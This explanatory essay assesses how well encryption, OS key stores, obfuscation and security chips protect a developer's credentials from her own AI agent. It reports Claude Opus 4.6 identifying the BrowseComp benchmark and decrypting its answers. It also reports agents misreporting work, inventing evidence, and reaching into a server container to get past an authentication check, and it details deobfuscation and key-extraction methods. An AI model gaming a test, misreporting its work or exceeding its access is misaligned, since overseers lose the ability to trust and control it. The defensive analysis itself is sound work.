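Whether encrypting a credential stops a developer's agent depends on where the decryption key is and when it is available. The strength of the cipher matters much less, provided it is a modern one. Unlike a film studio, which has to ship a key with every player, the developer can keep the key on another machine, memorize it, or let the operating system decide which programs may use it.

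### Six places for the key

The table assumes a strong cipher and an agent that runs under the developer's account. "Use" means any moment when someone legitimately needs the credential in readable form. Each cell lists what the agent can get.

| Where the key is | Before use | During use | After use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the encrypted data | The credential | The credential | The credential |
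| With the operating system, for any program of the same user | The credential, once she has logged in | The credential | The credential, until she logs out |
| With the operating system, for one named application | Encrypted data, unless the agent defeats the check | The same, plus whatever the application will do for the agent | The same as before use |
| In a person's head, as a passphrase | Encrypted data and unlimited guesses | The credential, if the program that decrypts it runs under her account | Any copy it made during use |
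| On another machine | Encrypted data, plus whatever that machine agrees to decrypt | The credential, if that machine sends it back | Any copy it made during use |
| With another person, who has published the matching public key | The credential, until she encrypts it and deletes the original | Encrypted data, because the other person decrypts it elsewhere | Encrypted data, plus any copy of the original |

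Encryption does nothing against the agent in the first row and very little against the one in the second. In the last three rows, it can constrain the agent, but only while the key is not on the machine.

### The BrowseComp answers

The developer's encrypted token file and script belong in the first row. Anthropic unintentionally tested this arrangement in early 2026 when it ran its Claude Opus 4.6 model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI had published the answers in encrypted form, and the means of decrypting them were also public.

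According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in two of the 1,266 tasks the model inferred that it was taking a test, identified the test without being told which it was, and decrypted the answers. In one case, it first processed about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, not credentials) on ordinary searches in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred that the question might come from a benchmark. It ruled out one candidate after checking 122 of that benchmark's questions, and eventually found BrowseComp's public code, which contained the decryption method.

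The model's web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, so the model found another copy on a different site and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In the first case it then confirmed its answer with a normal web search, but in the second it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that this took about 40.5 million tokens in one run, 38 times the median. The model tried the same strategy in 16 other tasks and failed because it ran into login pages or files it couldn't read. In four cases, it stopped looking for the answer, searched only for the benchmark, and never gave a usable reply.

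The Decoder also gives a rate of 0.87 percent for "such cases" when several copies of the model worked together, and 0.24 percent when one worked alone. These figures probably cover more than decryption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent results and three in the single-agent results, and dividing those counts by 1,266 gives the same two rates. If so, the two decryptions are a small part of the total.

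flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the model didn't break any encryption. The password was in the same public file as the encrypted answers, and OpenAI had published the few lines of code that used it. The post calls this obfuscation, useful for keeping readable answers out of search engines and not for much else. It also points out that login requirements blocked six of the model's attempts and file formats blocked three more, while the encryption blocked none.

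The objection is correct, and it makes the case more relevant to the developer. Her folder has the same flaw as OpenAI's file, and a stronger cipher wouldn't have helped in either case. The model was slowed down because it didn't know that a key existed or where to look for it. Her agent's search would be much shorter, because the script that uses the key is in the folder where the agent works.

The case shows that an agent may go to great lengths to find a key when it can't reach its goal the ordinary way. It is weaker evidence about whether agents will disobey, because Anthropic had not restricted how the model could search, and for that reason didn't treat the behaviour as a security problem.

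### Windows and the logged-in user

An operating system can manage the key so that it isn't lying in a file beside the data. Windows has done this since Windows 2000 through its Data Protection API (DPAPI). A program gives DPAPI a secret and receives an encrypted version, which the program stores itself. When it needs the secret again, it hands the encrypted version back. Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* (2001) describes the steps in Windows XP:

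1. Windows generates a master key of 512 random bits.
2. It derives another key from the user's login password and encrypts the master key with it. The derivation repeats a calculation 4,000 times, which slows down anyone who tries to guess the password.
3. For each secret, it combines the master key with fresh random data to produce a session key, and encrypts the secret with that.
4. It stores the random data with the encrypted secret but discards the session key, which it can recalculate later.

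The chain of keys ends with a password the user remembers, so the last key doesn't have to be stored. Someone who steals the disk has to guess her password. But once she logs in, Windows uses the chain to decrypt data for any program she runs. Microsoft acknowledged in 2001 that all applications running under one account can read any protected data they know about. Microsoft's *Some choices for encrypting data so that it can be decrypted only* (2024) likewise says that any process within the chosen scope, which is either one user on the machine or every user on it, can recover the data.

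The developer's agent is one of those processes. If her script protects the token with DPAPI, the agent can use Windows to decrypt it just as the script does.

An application can supply an extra secret that Windows also requires for decryption, but storing that secret raises the original problem again. The 2001 article warns that if the application saves it unprotected, an adversary can read and use it. The application can instead have Windows ask the user for an additional password, and the credential then belongs in the passphrase row of the table.

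A password prompt doesn't always prevent programs from getting the key. Chrome used to ask for the Windows password before displaying a saved password, and a reader commenting on the 2024 post called the prompt "purely theatrical". Chrome could fill in the same password on a website without asking, so the key must already have been available to programs running under that account.

DPAPI is much more useful if the agent has its own account, because the agent then can't get Windows to decrypt a file protected for the developer's account, even if it obtains the file. This protection is lost if the programmer selects the machine-wide scope, which lets any process on the computer decrypt the data. The 2001 article says this option gives no "real" protection and advises against using it for users' data on workstations, although it can make sense on a server where no untrusted user may log in.

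### Keys for a single application

Apple's Keychain stores credentials on Macs. The Eclectic Light Company's *An introduction to keychains and how they've changed* (2023) explains that a user's login keychain opens automatically when she logs in, but macOS also checks whether to trust a program before giving it access to the contents.

According to Apple's *Access Control Lists*, each item has a list of operations, such as signing a document with a private key, and the applications trusted to perform them. macOS refuses any operation that isn't on the list. If the operation is listed, macOS grants access to the applications trusted to perform it and asks the user about any others. The user can choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow. Always Allow adds the application to the list, so macOS won't ask about it again.

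Macs also have a newer kind of keychain. According to Apple's *TN3137*, it uses permissions in a program's digital signature to determine what the program may read, instead of a list that the user can extend by clicking.

Checking which application requests a credential can stop an agent that DPAPI would not. But the check doesn't identify who is directing the application. If the developer chooses Always Allow for the general-purpose program that runs her scripts, macOS can't distinguish her scripts from the agent's, because the same program runs both. The agent may also be able to operate a trusted application. For example, an agent that controls her browser can act on every site where she is logged in, without extracting anything from the credential store.

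The prompt protects the credential only if the user answers it correctly. If a request appears during a task she gave the agent, she may well assume that the task needs the credential.

### How long App-Bound Encryption held

Chrome provides the best public record of how such a check fares against determined attackers, in its case infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and cookies. A login cookie is data that a browser sends to a website to show that the user has already logged in, so it works as a bearer token.

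Chrome on Windows had relied on DPAPI to protect cookies. According to Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024), this protected them from other users of the machine but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user. Google therefore introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 in July 2024, starting with cookies. A service with more privileges than the user's own programs writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data. When a program later requests decryption, the service returns an error unless that program is Chrome.

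This puts the check outside the user's trust domain, where an ordinary program can't rewrite it. Cimpanu writes in *Stealer devs bypass Chrome's new cookie protection* that infostealers at first could no longer steal cookies from infected machines after the mid-July release, and that their developers spent the next two months looking for ways around the feature.

BleepingComputer reported that the developers of the infostealers Meduza and WhiteSnake had updated their products by early September 2024. Lumma's developers followed about a week or two later, and those of Vidar and StealC in the second half of the month. The makers of another infostealer, Rhadamanthys, claimed they had needed only ten minutes. Two researchers tested some of the developers' claims, which criminals selling software have an incentive to exaggerate. Both found that Lumma could take cookies from Chrome 129, then the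 latest version, and one found that Vidar could too. Lumma's developers told customers that the new method didn't require administrator rights.

Cimpanu recalls an earlier, similar case in February 2020, when a change to Chrome's password protection disabled several infostealers for a few weeks, until their developers released updates.

When Google announced App-Bound Encryption, it described ways malware might still succeed, and argued that these would be more conspicuous and so easier for antivirus software to detect. After the bypasses appeared, a spokesperson told BleepingComputer that Google had seen the shift in behaviour it expected. The feature may have succeeded by that standard, but Google gave no figures for how many thefts were prevented or detected.

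The two months matter less to the developer than the fact that, once an infostealer's makers had found a method, they could send it to all their customers in an update. An agent following an attacker's instructions could likewise use a method someone else has worked out. An agent that is only trying to finish its task is more likely to stop when refused, or at least to leave evidence if it continues. Chrome records failed identity checks in the system log, and Google wrote that the feature helps defenders "draw a clear line in the sand" about how other programs may behave.

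In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger write that malware with access to a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies. They conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system. Their alternative uses keys held in a security chip, so that a stolen cookie soon stops working.

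### Guessing a passphrase

If the key exists only as a passphrase the developer has memorized, the agent can't get it from another program, but it can still copy the encrypted file and guess. A short PIN is enough for a bank card because the bank or the card counts wrong attempts and blocks further ones. A copied file has no such limit, so its protection depends only on the number of possible passphrases and how much computation each guess takes.

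Suppose the agent can test a million passphrases a second. A six-digit PIN has 10⁶ possibilities. A passphrase of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 (one word for each result of rolling five dice) has 7,776⁶, or about 2.2 × 10²³. The table shows how long the agent would take to try every possibility in each case, both at that speed and on hardware a million times faster. On average, it would succeed halfway through.

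| Secret | Possibilities | A million guesses a second | A trillion guesses a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-digit PIN | 10⁶ | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| Four random words | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 116 years | 1 hour |
| Six random words | 2.2 × 10²³ | 7 billion years | 7,000 years |

Making each guess require more computation slows an agent down, but not enough to protect a six-digit PIN. If a program repeats its calculation 4,000 times for each guess, as DPAPI did in Windows XP, an agent that can do a million calculations a second needs about 67 minutes to try every PIN.

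The figures for words hold only if dice or a computer chose the words at random. A song lyric may have more than six words and still be one of the first things a guesser tries. An agent on the developer's machine may also be able to read her notes, her messages and perhaps her other passwords, which would give it better first guesses than a stranger would have.

A good passphrase therefore protects the credential from the agent until somebody types it. After that, protection depends on the program that receives the passphrase. If that program runs under the developer's account, the agent may be able to read its memory, or may have altered the program beforehand to keep a copy of what she types. The program can erase the key as soon as it has finished, which shortens the exposure but doesn't remove it.

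If the passphrase leaks, the developer has to replace the token as well as the passphrase, because the old passphrase still opens old copies of the encrypted file.

This arrangement works best for credentials that she needs rarely and uses herself. For instance, she might encrypt the recovery codes for her code-hosting account and decrypt them on another computer.

### Keys that stay on another machine

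Moving the key to another machine removes the need to type anything, but somebody has to decide when that machine will decrypt. Suppose a server holds the key to the developer's token file and decrypts the file for any program that presents her login. The agent can present that login too, so it gets the token it needs without ever seeing the key. The separation helps only if the server refuses some requests, or if it uses the token itself and returns only the result.

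With public-key encryption, the private key needed for decryption never has to be on the developer's machine. Suppose she creates a token for a colleague's server, encrypts it with the server's public key and deletes the original. The agent can read the encrypted file and the public key, and can run the encryption program, but it can't decrypt the file without the private key. Modern methods mix fresh random data into each encryption, so the agent also can't identify the secret by encrypting likely values and comparing the results. This protects even a six-digit PIN, which would be too easy to guess if it were used as a passphrase.

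The token is vulnerable before it is encrypted, while it is on the developer's machine in readable form. By the time she encrypts it, the agent may have copied it or a log may have recorded it. The agent might also replace the public key with one of its own before she uses it. She can avoid exposing the token by creating it on the server where it will be used, and she can detect a replaced key by comparing it with a copy that the agent can't change.

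DPAPI uses both of these ideas on company networks. According to Microsoft's 2001 article, Windows encrypts a copy of each master key with the public key of a domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts. The private key stays on that server. If a user's password can't unlock her master key, her machine sends the encrypted copy to the domain controller, which decrypts it and returns the master key over a protected connection. Someone who steals the encrypted copy from her disk can't decrypt it without the private key. But because the server returns the master key, the protection depends on how well the server checks who is asking.

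### Attacking the cipher itself

If an agent can't reach the key or guess the passphrase, it would have to break the cipher. AI systems are now good enough at cryptography that this possibility is worth examining. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on a weakened form of AES.

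Cryptanalysts often study versions of AES-128 with fewer than its ten rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. The new attack works on seven rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, mainly because it avoids trying 256 values at one stage. Finding it cost about $100,000 and took a billion tokens of model output. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

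The attack still wouldn't open the developer's file. It doesn't break the full cipher, which has three more rounds. Even against the weakened cipher, the attacker has to get the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. An agent that has found an encrypted file usually can't get the key's owner to encrypt anything.

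Other results from 2026 follow the same pattern, though some of the improvements are large. Anthropic also reported a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken. In December Meta doubled the reach of a statistical test against a weakened version of another cipher, AEGIS-128L, but found no weakness in the full cipher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026).

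The future security of public-key methods is less certain because they rest on highly structured mathematical problems, which give an attacker more to exploit. The July results included an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. On 30 November Anthropic published new methods that a quantum computer could use against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist such computers. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that these methods pose no immediate threat to existing cryptography and that rumours of a break in RSA, an older public-key system, were false.

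A few days later, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find other weaknesses, as BagheeraAltered (2026) writes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*. The companies say these don't affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They haven't disclosed which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. Both intend to switch their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Chrome will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key in website certificates in March. These steps suggest the concern is older public-key methods, not ciphers like AES, but neither company has said so.

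A developer who encrypts a token with a passphrase or a random AES key has no publicly known reason to change her cipher. If she encrypts it to someone's public key with an older method, an agent that copies the file, or whoever receives the copy, might be able to decrypt it in a few years. That would be serious for private letters or medical records, which can't be replaced, but a token she cancels next month will be useless by then.

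## How much work does obfuscation cost an AI agent?

An AI agent can't decrypt data protected by a modern cipher if the key is stored elsewhere. But if the developer leaves the key in an obfuscated program on her machine, the agent only has to defeat the obfuscation. In the white-box contests, human experts needed up to 51 days to break the hardest programs. In 2026, several groups gave similar tasks to AI agents and recorded how often the agents succeeded, how long they took and how much it cost.

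An agent can reverse engineer a program by reading its instructions (static analysis), by running it and watching what happens (dynamic analysis), or both. Some of the experiments allowed only static analysis, which explains much of the disagreement between results.

### 432 programs with a key inside

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 432 small programs for *CREBench*. Each program uses a built-in key to encrypt the user's input, then compares the result with a stored value. The agent has to find the input that produces a match, normally by identifying the cipher, extracting the key and decrypting the stored value.

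The programs combine 48 ciphers with three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. Some store the key in one piece, some in fragments, and some calculate it from a starting number when they run. At the hardest level, the compiler has rearranged the code for speed, and the program disguises the fixed tables that help an analyst recognize a cipher.

Eight models had three attempts at each program. GPT-5.4 did best, finding the right input for 59 percent of the programs. It scored 64 out of 100 on a scale that also gives credit for naming the cipher, extracting the key and writing a working copy of the encryption. Three human experts, working as a team without language models, scored 92.

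The gap is larger than those two scores suggest, because the experts worked on only 48 programs, all from the hardest level. On the same 48, GPT-5.4 scored 47.6 and found 39.6 percent of the inputs, while the experts found 89.6 percent in one attempt of up to two hours per program. The software around the model explains part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent, it found 52.1 percent of the inputs on 48 of the hardest programs.

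How a program stored its key made little difference to the scores. Even if a developer splits her key into pieces or calculates it at runtime, the program has to assemble the whole key in memory before using it, and an agent that runs the program can look for it there.

Disguising the tables worked better. A standard tool that recognizes ciphers by their tables identified 20 of the 48 ciphers without the disguise and one with it, and the models' scores fell too. The models also did much worse on rare ciphers than on common ones, averaging 92 points on RC4, a famous old cipher, and 13 on the obscure SC2000. The developer can't switch to a rare algorithm if her code-hosting service accepts only standard signatures.

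Agents are still worse than experts at this, but they have automated work that older software couldn't do. Two established analysis tools, running without a language model, finished none of the programs within an hour.

### Five minutes per program

*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models, which had five minutes per program and could both read and run it. Twelve of the programs, each with 17 to 54 lines of source code, came from the researchers' own templates. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of these, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. On eight larger and less regular puzzles from public collections, GPT-5.5 solved three, Claude Opus 4.7 solved two and Kimi K2 solved one.

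The results for individual programs put a rough price on each type of protection. These are GPT-5.5's figures, from one run per program:

| Type of protection | Time | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: password stored as plain text | 44 seconds | $0.10 |
| Encoded password | 47 seconds | $0.27 |
| Small invented instruction language | 69 seconds | $0.39 |
| Data decrypted only while the program runs | 91 seconds | $0.52 |
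| Checks for someone watching the program | 92 seconds | $0.56 |
| Misleading branches | 134 seconds | $0.97 |

Each protection added at most a minute and a half and less than a dollar. A large file added more time and expense than any of them. One program had no deliberate protection and only 37 lines of source code, but it was written in Go, which adds so much supporting code that the finished file was 1.2 megabytes. GPT-5.5 needed 249 seconds and $2.69 to solve it, compared with 74 seconds and $0.45 for a similar program in C. No model solved the version in Rust, which also adds supporting code.

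In every failed run, the model ran out of time before submitting an answer. More time would presumably have helped with some of the public puzzles, but other experiments suggest that it wouldn't have helped with most. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 contest tasks with a limit of $3 per task. The models solved between 45 and 62 percent of the tasks. Raising the limit to $5 let Claude Opus 4.7 solve 14 percent of the tasks it had failed, and similar changes let other models solve 10 to 15 percent of theirs.

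Of the successful runs, 70 percent finished within two minutes and 85 percent within five. On the harder tasks, failed runs usually worked out the program's general structure, but only 46 percent recognized the central calculation, compared with 76 percent of successful runs. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models failed for lack of competence rather than resources. If so, a model can solve some programs within minutes and fail on others even with a somewhat larger budget, so obfuscation doesn't simply multiply an agent's costs. But the study only raised the budget from $3 to $5, which doesn't show what a model could do with $500.

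Contest results may also overstate the models' ability, because people publish solutions to the tasks. Opus 4.7 gave the exact answer to two of the 27 easier tasks from the description alone. Renaming the harder challenges was enough to make three models fail between 8 and 30 percent of those they had previously solved. Nobody has published a solution to the developer's own program, unless she used a public tool to protect it.

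### One password check in 22 versions

Few of these programs were heavily protected. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) points out that many studies leave out obfuscated programs, although commercial software commonly uses obfuscation.

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* fills part of that gap. In April 2026 engineers at Elastic, a software company that analyses malware, took a short program that checks a password and used an academic obfuscator to make 21 protected versions of it. They combined five methods:

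- **Rewritten arithmetic** replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent. For example, x + y equals (x XOR y) + 2·(x AND y), so 5 + 3 becomes 6 + 2·1.
- **Encoded constants** make the program calculate fixed values that it would normally store.
- **Flattening** cuts the program into blocks and has a central dispatcher choose the next one, which hides the order of the steps.
- **Virtualization** translates the program into an invented instruction language and adds an interpreter for it.
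- **Run-time generation** stores the code in a disguised form and produces the real instructions only while the program runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the password by reading the program, without running it. Technical faults spoiled two of the tests, which left 20:

| Protection | Versions tested | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One method | 6 | 4 |
| Two methods | 6 | 3 |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 |

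The unprotected program took the model just under two minutes and cost $0.43. The most expensive success, against virtualization, took 25 minutes and cost $6.

The engineers repeated six of the solved versions with the obfuscator's most aggressive settings, and the model solved all six again. The version that combined flattening with rewritten arithmetic cost 4.5 times as much to solve, $6.60 instead of $1.47, and took 35 minutes instead of 8. The other five cost between 0.8 and 1.5 times as much as before. Some of this variation is chance, since the unprotected program was also 16 percent cheaper to solve the second time.

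The seven failures against heavier combinations are the best evidence in these experiments that layering works, but seven is a small sample. A model with a one in three chance of solving each version would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. A second copy of the model also supervised the tests and stopped most of the failed attempts when it judged them stuck, typically after a few dollars of spending. In one version with two layers of virtualization, the model worked out the outer layer but used most of its budget on it. Elastic Security Labs thinks the model might have finished with more money and a little guidance.

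Elastic's main concern was whether a company could afford to analyse large numbers of programs this way. A few dollars per program can make that impractical, but the developer's agent has only one program to analyse.

### Running the program instead of understanding it

The engineers also had Opus 4.6 write new obfuscation, tested it against fresh copies of the same model, and improved it each time a copy solved it. Within a one-week project, they had three designs that the model couldn't solve. One wraps the password check in 100,000 layers of encryption, each holding part of the key to the next. A computer runs through all of them in about 55 milliseconds. The model wasn't allowed to run the program, so it tried to reproduce the layers with its own much slower code and reached the $10 spending limit after 56 minutes.

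An agent on the developer's machine could start the program and wait the 55 milliseconds. Elastic's engineers expect this advantage to be short-lived for the same reason.

Other experiments show how much difference running a program makes. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at the company Ricerca Security, tested three agents in December 2025 on 24 tasks from that year's security contests, with up to three attempts per task. Claude Code solved 15 tasks, Codex 14 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 19. Together, the agents solved 21 of the 24.

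Opus 4.6 had failed on all four of Elastic's versions with run-time generation, but in the contest tasks, all three agents solved a program that generated its code while running, taking between 9 and 47 minutes. When a program unpacked its real code at the start, the agents let it run and copied the unpacked code from memory. When another shut down because it detected a debugger, they removed the check. Eight tasks used invented instruction languages, and agents solved six of them by writing their own interpreters or translators.

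Two of the agents also repeated all 24 tasks without a decompiler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code. The outcome stayed the same for 20 tasks, and three others were solved only without the decompiler. Protection that mainly confuses decompilers is therefore unlikely to stop an agent.

Some protections did work. One program was so hard to observe while running that none of the agents made progress. Another used a scrambled version of a standard instruction set. Human contestants could find the scrambled part by consulting the original's public source code, but the agents kept assuming that the standard rules applied.

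Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protection, looked for defences that would withstand an unsupervised agent. Its researchers hid text strings in small programs, with protection ranging from none to their full set of methods, and asked Claude agents to recover the strings. Most sessions used Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The programs were built for a different type of processor, which the agents could emulate in software.

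The agents took about 45 minutes on average to recover a secret. They typically found the hidden data and the routine that decoded it, then copied out the routine and ran it separately, without needing to understand the surrounding code. The researchers never saw an agent defeat a protection, because the agents bypassed every one.

An agent can sometimes get around other protections as well as obfuscation. Quarkslab gave one an Android app that proved its identity to a server, using a calculation that depended on information only the server had. The agent recorded genuine messages and tried to reuse them, but the server rejected them. It then noticed that the server was running in a container on the same computer, and read what it needed from there. A developer who moves her token into another process on her laptop could have the same problem, unless something stops the agent from reaching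 that process.

### Do layers still work?

Elastic's engineers conclude that AI is far from overcoming obfuscation, although models now easily break the classic methods. Quarkslab also denies that AI has made obfuscation pointless, since its agents never deobfuscated anything, but they did recover the strings. Obfuscation that gives this result would partly protect a company that wants to stop rivals from understanding an algorithm, but it doesn't protect a key that a developer has hidden in the code.

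Tests of deobfuscation are a weak guide to whether an agent can find a key, because an agent looking for a key can ignore most of the obfuscated code. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), for example, measures how well models turn an obfuscated program back into readable code. It reports that reasoning models hold up better than others as the layers of obfuscation increase. At the heaviest level, DeepSeek-R1, an older model, preserved about 63 percent of a program's meaning by the benchmark's measure.

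The developer's agent can run the program on the machine it was made for, so the experiments that allowed this are more relevant to her. They give her little reason to rely on layered obfuscation, but they don't show that it always fails. Quarkslab gives no success rate, and its average doesn't cover the sessions in which the agent never found the strings. Few of the contest tasks stacked as many methods as Elastic's hardest versions did. The evidence still lacks an experiment that combines heavy layering with permission to run the program and reports how often the agents succeed.

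Quarkslab proposes mixing information about the program's environment into the key, so that the program would produce a believable but wrong result when observed or emulated. This could hinder someone who takes the program elsewhere to study it. But the developer's agent already works in the right environment, so it only has to avoid disturbing the program while watching it.

Newer models have since replaced many of the ones in these experiments, though newer models don't always do better on a given task. Benkraouda and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 solved more than Opus 4.5 (62 percent versus 52), but GPT-5.4 solved fewer than the older GPT-5 (49 percent versus 55). Still, a developer choosing a protection today has to expect it to face models that nobody has tested it against.

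### Wrong theories and invented results

Nishizaka and colleagues read the logs of failed agent runs and found four recurring weaknesses. Agents expect programs to resemble familiar ones, trust their first observations too readily, lose track of earlier evidence in long runs, and stick with plans that aren't working. A defender might try to exploit these weaknesses.

Agents made many similar mistakes in the other experiments. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini wrongly identified ciphers as AES 306 times. Quarkslab's protected program checks its surroundings for signs of tampering, and agents repeatedly mistook this for spyware, sometimes inventing evidence to support the theory. Another agent saw "sh2" in a file name, where it stood for "string hider, version 2", but took it to mean a processor from the 1990s and went looking for one.

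Decoys exploit the same weaknesses. One contest program contained a checking routine that never ran, and several agents worked out an answer from it. Elastic's engineers hid a password check in a modified encryption library used by an ordinary-looking encryption program. The model failed to find the check even when they told it that something was hidden. They believe a skilled person would find it in less than five minutes.

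Planted instructions are less dependable. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that text inside a program led two models without safeguards to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, but none of Elastic's hidden instructions worked on Opus 4.6.

Decoy credentials work poorly because an agent can easily test them. A service rejects a false token within a second, so the agent knows to keep looking, although the service has a record of the attempt. The agent can test a signing key by checking a signature against the public key. Quarkslab's design relies on the agent having no such check.

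Agents also misreport what they have done. Quarkslab asked for a script that would extract the strings, but some agents delivered scripts that only printed them. One script's introduction described a processor emulator that the code didn't contain. That agent had done real analysis elsewhere and dropped the emulator along the way. In other cases, the agent had solved a smaller problem or reused an answer from an earlier session.

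In one test, the researchers accidentally left the list of hidden strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found it, returned the correct strings and described a decryption it had never carried out.

A developer can test her own obfuscation by asking an agent to break it, but she can't rely on the agent's account of what happened. She needs to check the result herself and read the record of the agent's commands, because even a correct key may have come from a copy in an old log. That would leave the obfuscation untested but reveal a more urgent problem. She also needs to repeat the test several times, since an agent that fails once might succeed on another attempt.

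### Will the token expire first?

Obfuscation protects a credential only while recovering it takes longer than the credential lives or costs more than it is worth. If T is the time an agent needs, L the credential's remaining life, C the cost of recovery and V the credential's value to whoever directs the agent, then at least one of these must hold:

T > L or C > V.

T and C refer to the agent's easiest route, even if that route bypasses the obfuscation. For the developer's current script, T is a few seconds, because the agent can read the token in the script's request. The test is more interesting for a secret that a program uses without revealing, such as a signing key, or for a token that the agent has to find before the program sends it.

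Elastic's version with flattening and rewritten arithmetic can serve as an example. Suppose the agent starts work as soon as the developer's service issues the token:

| | Default settings | Strongest settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to recover | 8 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Cost to recover | $1.47 | $6.60 |
| Time left on a one-hour token | 52 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Share of a one-year token's life used up | 0.0015% | 0.0066% |

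Neither token passes the time condition. The stronger version would have to take 1.7 times as long to solve to outlast a one-hour token, and about 15,000 times as long to outlast a one-year token. Even 25 minutes is plenty of time to copy a private repository.

The strongest settings make extracting the token unprofitable only if it is worth less than $6.60. A one-hour token that can only submit changes to a practice project might be worth that little, but a one-year token that can read all of a company's code is unlikely to be.

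The cost condition also depends on somebody comparing the cost with the benefit. If an outsider hijacks the agent with planted text, the outsider pays almost nothing because the developer pays for the computing. An agent that is only trying to finish its task may not weigh the cost at all. One of the BrowseComp runs used 40 million tokens to answer a single question. A spending limit of $5 per task would have stopped the $6.60 recovery, but an agent that saves its notes can continue during the next task.

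Elastic's figures come from a single run per setting, on a program of a few dozen lines, with a model that couldn't run it. A larger program would probably take longer, and a newer model or permission to run the program could make recovery much faster. The developer therefore needs a wide margin, particularly if the agent gets many chances. Even if the protection leaves an agent a 10 percent chance of recovering an hourly token before it expires, an agent that tries every hour has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one token in a day, assuming the attempts are independent.

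Real attempts wouldn't be independent, which would mostly hurt the developer. An agent that has recovered one token can reuse its method on the next, unless she changes the obfuscation every time.

Shortening the token's life is easier. Elastic's strongest settings made recovery 4.3 times slower, while replacing a one-hour token with a five-minute one cuts the available time by a factor of 12. In Elastic's test, a five-minute token would have expired before the model defeated even the default obfuscation. Without obfuscation, the model would have had about three minutes left to use the token.

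## Can a security chip keep a secret on the agent's own machine?

Replacing a token every five minutes limits how long a stolen copy works, but each new token still reaches the developer's machine in a form the agent can read. Security hardware can keep a secret on that machine without giving other software a readable copy. A key store holds a cryptographic key and uses it on request, while an enclave runs a program in memory that the rest of the machine can't read.

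### Keys that stay in the chip

Most recent Windows computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that follows a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Windows 11 requires one (TechSpot, *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws*, 2026). Apple's counterpart is the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside its chips. Despite the name, it is a key store, because ordinary apps can't run their own programs in it. A hardware token is a small plug-in device that does the same job.

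Each of these can create a pair of keys, give out the public key and keep the private one. A program that needs a signature sends the chip a message, or a hash of it, and gets the signature back.

The developer could use such a key instead of her token. She would register the public key with her code-hosting service and change her script so that the chip signs each request. The agent could still read the script, rewrite it and search its memory, but the private key would never be in the script or its memory. Copying the script to another machine defeats a white-box cipher, but it wouldn't work here because the other machine wouldn't have the chip.

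This works only if the service accepts signatures. If the service requires a bearer token, the chip can encrypt the token for storage, but the token has to be decrypted each time the script needs it, and the agent can request the same decryption. In that case, the chip is little better than the software key stores in Windows.

Even if the signing key never leaves the chip, the agent can request signatures for as long as it can reach the chip, and it may be able to save them for later. At five signatures a second, it could collect 144,000 in eight hours. If it chooses the date in each request, it could date some of them next month. The service can block saved signatures by sending a fresh random number, called a challenge, and accepting only signatures that cover it. The agent can't request a signature on a number it hasn't seen, so its access to the service ends when it can no longer reach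 the chip.

### PINs and touch

A security chip such as a TPM can require a PIN before it uses a key and, unlike a copied file, it counts wrong guesses. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), Microsoft's default settings lock the TPM after 32 wrong guesses and remove one failure from the count every ten minutes. After its first 32 guesses, an agent gets six an hour. In a ten-hour night it could try about 92 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs. Trying all of them would take 69 days, and trying all six-digit PINs would take 19 years.

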